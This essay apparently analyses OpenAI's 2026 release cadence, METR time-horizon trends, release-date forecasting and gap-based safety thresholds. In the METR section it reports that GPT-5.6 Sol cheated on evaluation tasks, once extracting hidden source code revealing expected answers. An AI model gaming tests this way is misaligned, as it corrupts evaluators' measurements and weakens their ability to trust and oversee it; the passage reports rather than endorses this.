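In June 2026 the US government began to influence OpenAI's release schedule directly. *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (Riley, 2026) reports that Altman told staff officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the GPT-5.6 preview. The request for this vetting came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Earlier that month, the administration had forced Anthropic to take two models offline on national security grounds. Altman called the staggered release the fastest way to a broad release, which he hoped would follow "a couple of weeks later".

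It took 13 days. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported Altman saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions during the review. OpenAI's own stated reason for the phased release was that tests could not cover every way someone might use the model, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its tests.

GPT-6 Astra did reach that level. OpenAI gave it first to selected businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that OpenAI had also paused some model development for two weeks earlier in the summer, after two models in testing were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.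 OpenAI first discussed Astra publicly 27 days before outsiders could use it, but it had given no earlier launch date, so it is unclear how much of that time was delay.

These interruptions lasted days or weeks, long enough to explain the slightly longer waits since GPT-5.4. With so few gaps to compare, the longer waits could also be due to chance. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra had a clearer effect. If OpenAI had released it in October as planned, it would have split the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra into two shorter gaps.

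On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Such limits would restrict how capable a model can be, but not how often a company releases one. A company that had reached a limit could still release cheaper or more specialised models every few weeks, so the gaps between releases could stay short even if the most capable models stopped improving.

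## How to use the release record in a forecast

A forecaster can use the dates in OpenAI's release record to estimate roughly when the next model will come. To estimate how fast the models' abilities are growing, the forecaster also needs a measure of how much each model improved on the last.

### Gain per release

Progress per year is the gain per release multiplied by the number of releases per year. If a company splits one large yearly improvement into seven small ones, it releases seven times as often but advances no faster.

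Checking whether this happened at OpenAI requires a test that covers several generations of models. Few tests do, because later models get nearly everything right on the ones GPT-3 could partly pass. One exception is the time horizon, measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person, mostly by timing people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This is how long tasks of that difficulty take a person, and the model usually works several times faster.

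Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had 36 times the time horizon of GPT-3, and that GPT-5 had 25 times that of GPT-4. The first increase was larger but also took longer, so a fair comparison uses the time per doubling.

| Step | Days between announcements | Growth in time horizon | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1,020 | 36-fold | 5.2 | 197 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 25-fold | 4.6 | 189 |

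The two rates are almost the same, although OpenAI released models far more often in the second period. If InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo count as releases, the average gap between releases in the table fell from 340 days to 125. The average gain per release also fell, from about 3.3-fold to 1.6-fold, which nearly offset the shorter gaps.

If the time horizon doubles every 189 days, it would grow by about 20% in 49 days, the typical gap between numbered releases since GPT-5. A two-hour horizon would become 2 hours 24 minutes, a difference too small for METR's test to detect reliably.

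### Whether growth has sped up since GPT-5

METR's first result for an OpenAI model released after GPT-5 shows why comparing two releases is an unreliable way to estimate a trend. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, 18% longer than that of GPT-5, which was released 104 days earlier. At that rate, the time horizon would take well over a year to double. But the plausible range for the new model ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and METR considered the result on trend.

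A longer interval should give a clearer answer, and the GPT-5.6 preview came 323 days after GPT-5. But METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how METR treats attempts in which the model cheated. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Days per doubling since GPT-5 |
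|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 140 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 65 |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Fewer than 47 |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Even under its usual rule, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which corresponds to doubling times from 286 days down to 78. METR had also changed its set of tasks since it first tested GPT-5. If GPT-5's horizon were an hour and a quarter longer on the new tasks, the estimated doubling time would rise from 140 days to about 190, and the apparent speed-up would disappear.

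The figure for GPT-6 Astra is even less precise. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models including Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the length of tasks models can complete has doubled about every 95 days since GPT-5.

Trends across all companies' models are more reliable because they use many more results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. An early 2026 analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. There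 was no sign of that by November 2026, when the doubling time reported by Faisal was still about 3.6 months (110 days).

So the rate has probably risen across the industry. At 110 days per doubling, growth over a 49-day gap is about 36% instead of 20%. The evidence comes from test scores, which already showed the speed-up in August 2025, three months before OpenAI began its run of point releases.

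A forecast depends heavily on the growth rate it assumes. In January 2026 the best model METR had measured, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the forecast to 24 in case growth had sped up (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. With a doubling time of 110 days, the same starting point would have given about 60 hours.

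### Limits of the time horizon

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used until the autumn of 2026. When METR (2026) revised the set in January, it acknowledged that it had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. It added much longer tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Frequent releases also make measurement harder, because each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR skips some models, and its list of measurements showed GPT-5.5 among the recent models that had not been measured.

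Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Epoch AI's ratio implies that GPT-4's horizon was about five and a half minutes, so more than half the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell within this easier range. All the growth since GPT-5 has been above it. Even if the doubling time had stayed the same, recent progress would be greater than the horizon figures indicate.

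Doubling times are more robust than individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less clear how far the trend applies to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether the model succeeded. METR compares the models with people new to a project, who need longer than those who already know it. In November METR also tried tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models. Its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

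In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI found for real work at the company and 41 times as long as Google found. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The ratios may be off because the extrapolated figures are estimated from a general ability index, not measured by METR. But a gap that large is a good reason not to treat a forecast of METR's horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in a job.

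### Why GPT-5 seemed a small step

On METR's measure, GPT-5 was about as far ahead of GPT-4 as the trend predicted. But people who used the newest models compared it with o3, which already had a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform*, a forum post from the week GPT-5 was released. About four of the 4.6 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had therefore already happened with o3. Grok 4 had reached 1 hour 50 minutes, so GPT-5 raised the record by only a quarter.

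The step from o3 to GPT-5 was small because it took only 113 days. The rate was one doubling every 197 days, the same as between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Had OpenAI released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, customers would have received all the improvement at once. Customers who went straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5 saw a larger jump than those who had used o3. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, though the testing setups differed.

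Some forecasters had better reasons than GPT-5's name to be disappointed by it. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring horizons of about eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached about two hours. Progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but there had been no very large jump. tdko took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which horizons grow at an ever-increasing rate. GPT-5 was useful evidence against a sudden acceleration, but it did not show that progress had slowed.

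### Predicting the next release date

By November 2023, only eight months after GPT-4, people were already expecting GPT-5. It came 21 months later.

In early 2025 a commenter on an online forum made a more careful forecast from computing power. Training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 calculations, so with the usual hundredfold increase for each whole-number version, GPT-5 would take 2 × 10^27. OpenAI's largest available system could perform only about 3 × 10^26 in three months. The planned data centre in Abilene, Texas, would be seven times as powerful, so the commenter expected GPT-5 in 2026 if OpenAI kept to its naming convention. OpenAI did not keep to it, and the 2026 date fits GPT-6 better.

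Altman's own statements were vaguer and held up better. On 12 February 2025 he said that GPT-4.5 was weeks away and GPT-5 months away. They came out 15 and 176 days later. On 4 April he said that OpenAI would sell o3 separately after all, with o3 and o4-mini due in a couple of weeks and GPT-5 in a few months. The first two came out after 12 days and GPT-5 after 125. In August 2025 he told reporters that the wait for GPT-6 would be shorter than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the wait was less than half as long. Statements about the next few weeks deserve weight because a company knows its own plans at that range, but "months" covers so many dates that it could hardly have been wrong.

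Outsiders can instead assume that the next gap will equal the median of the gaps so far. The table applies this rule to OpenAI's numbered releases, starting once three gaps since GPT-5 were known. Each forecast uses only the gaps known at the time.

| Next release | Date from the median gap | Actual date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 April 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 28 days early |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 7 days late |
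| GPT-5.6 (preview) | 11 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 15 days late |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 16 days late |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 October 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 30 days early |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 21 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 4 days early |

The forecasts missed by an average of 17 days. That's accurate enough to predict another model within a couple of months, but not the week of its release. The rule also doesn't predict what the next model will be. It would have treated GPT-6 as another point release, and it could not have predicted that the model after GPT-6 Astra would be cheaper.

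The rule failed badly for whole-number generations. The three gaps between whole-number releases from GPT-2 to GPT-5 had a median of 877 days, which would have put GPT-6 at the start of 2028. It came 16 months earlier. A median works only while the company keeps releasing models in the same way, and OpenAI had just changed how it released them.

If the next numbered model follows GPT-6.2 by the median gap of 49 days, it will come out on 5 January 2027. The shortest and longest gaps since GPT-5 give a range from 13 December 2026 to 23 February 2027.

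### A safety threshold that depends on the gap

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, also uses the time between model generations in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it causes a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation normally took 20 weeks, or 140 days. The step from o1-preview to o3 took 99 days by announcement and 216 by release, so a fifth of that time would be 20 or 43 days. The 28 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 would count only if GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5.1 as much as o3 did on o1.

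Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common version for all companies. A model would cross the line if it made progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They first calculate the rate of improvement from one frontier model to the next:

rₙ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) / (tₙ − tₙ₋₁)

C is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, t is its release date, and n marks the newest model that outscored all the company's earlier ones. The company has crossed the threshold if the two models came out at least three months apart and rₙ is at least five times r₀, the company's trend in an earlier fixed period.

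The second condition almost never holds at OpenAI's present pace. Of the nine gaps between numbered releases since GPT-5, only the first, at 98 days, was long enough, so the formula could not have detected any later improvement in the models, however fast it was.

Anterola and colleagues saw this problem and offer a repair, which is to compare the newest model with an earlier predecessor, k releases back:

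rₙ,ₖ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ)

When progress is steady or speeding up, the smallest k that reaches back at least three months is enough. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that means skipping GPT-6 Astra, released 75 days earlier, and using GPT-5.6 Sol, whose preview opened 144 days earlier.

They apply the repaired formula to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on the company's version of the index. Its predecessor had come out only 61 days earlier, so they compare it with the model before that, Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145. Mythos gained 16 points in the 134 days between the two releases, or about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 points a year. It would have had to gain about 30 points to cross the threshold.

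The fix still relies on public release dates, so a company could delay a release to stay under the threshold. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside audits may then be necessary. They would prefer to use the date a model first became available inside the company, but companies do not always publish it.

### How quickly evidence goes out of date

Frequent releases also shorten the useful life of research on AI. In an audit of 40 studies, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* found that the newest model tested was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Thirty-five studies included a model family that already had a public successor, and only three clearly reran any of their tests on a successor. The author chose the studies for variety, so the figures may not hold for AI research as a whole.

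In the audit, "calendar distance" means a model's age, and "generational distance" means the number of releases since it came out. On 5 December 2026, GPT-5.4 was 275 days old and five numbered models had followed it.

A forecast needs the rate of improvement as well as the number of releases. At the two doubling times discussed above, 189 and 110 days, the best time horizon would grow about threefold or sixfold in 281 days, whether the company released one model in that time or ten. A study's finding that AI cannot do a certain task may be out of date by the time the study is published. Findings about whether students trust a chatbot, or how a hospital fits one into its routine, may last longer because they depend less on what the newest model can do. It helps to find out exactly which model failed, and to try the same task on the current one, before using a published failure in a forecast.
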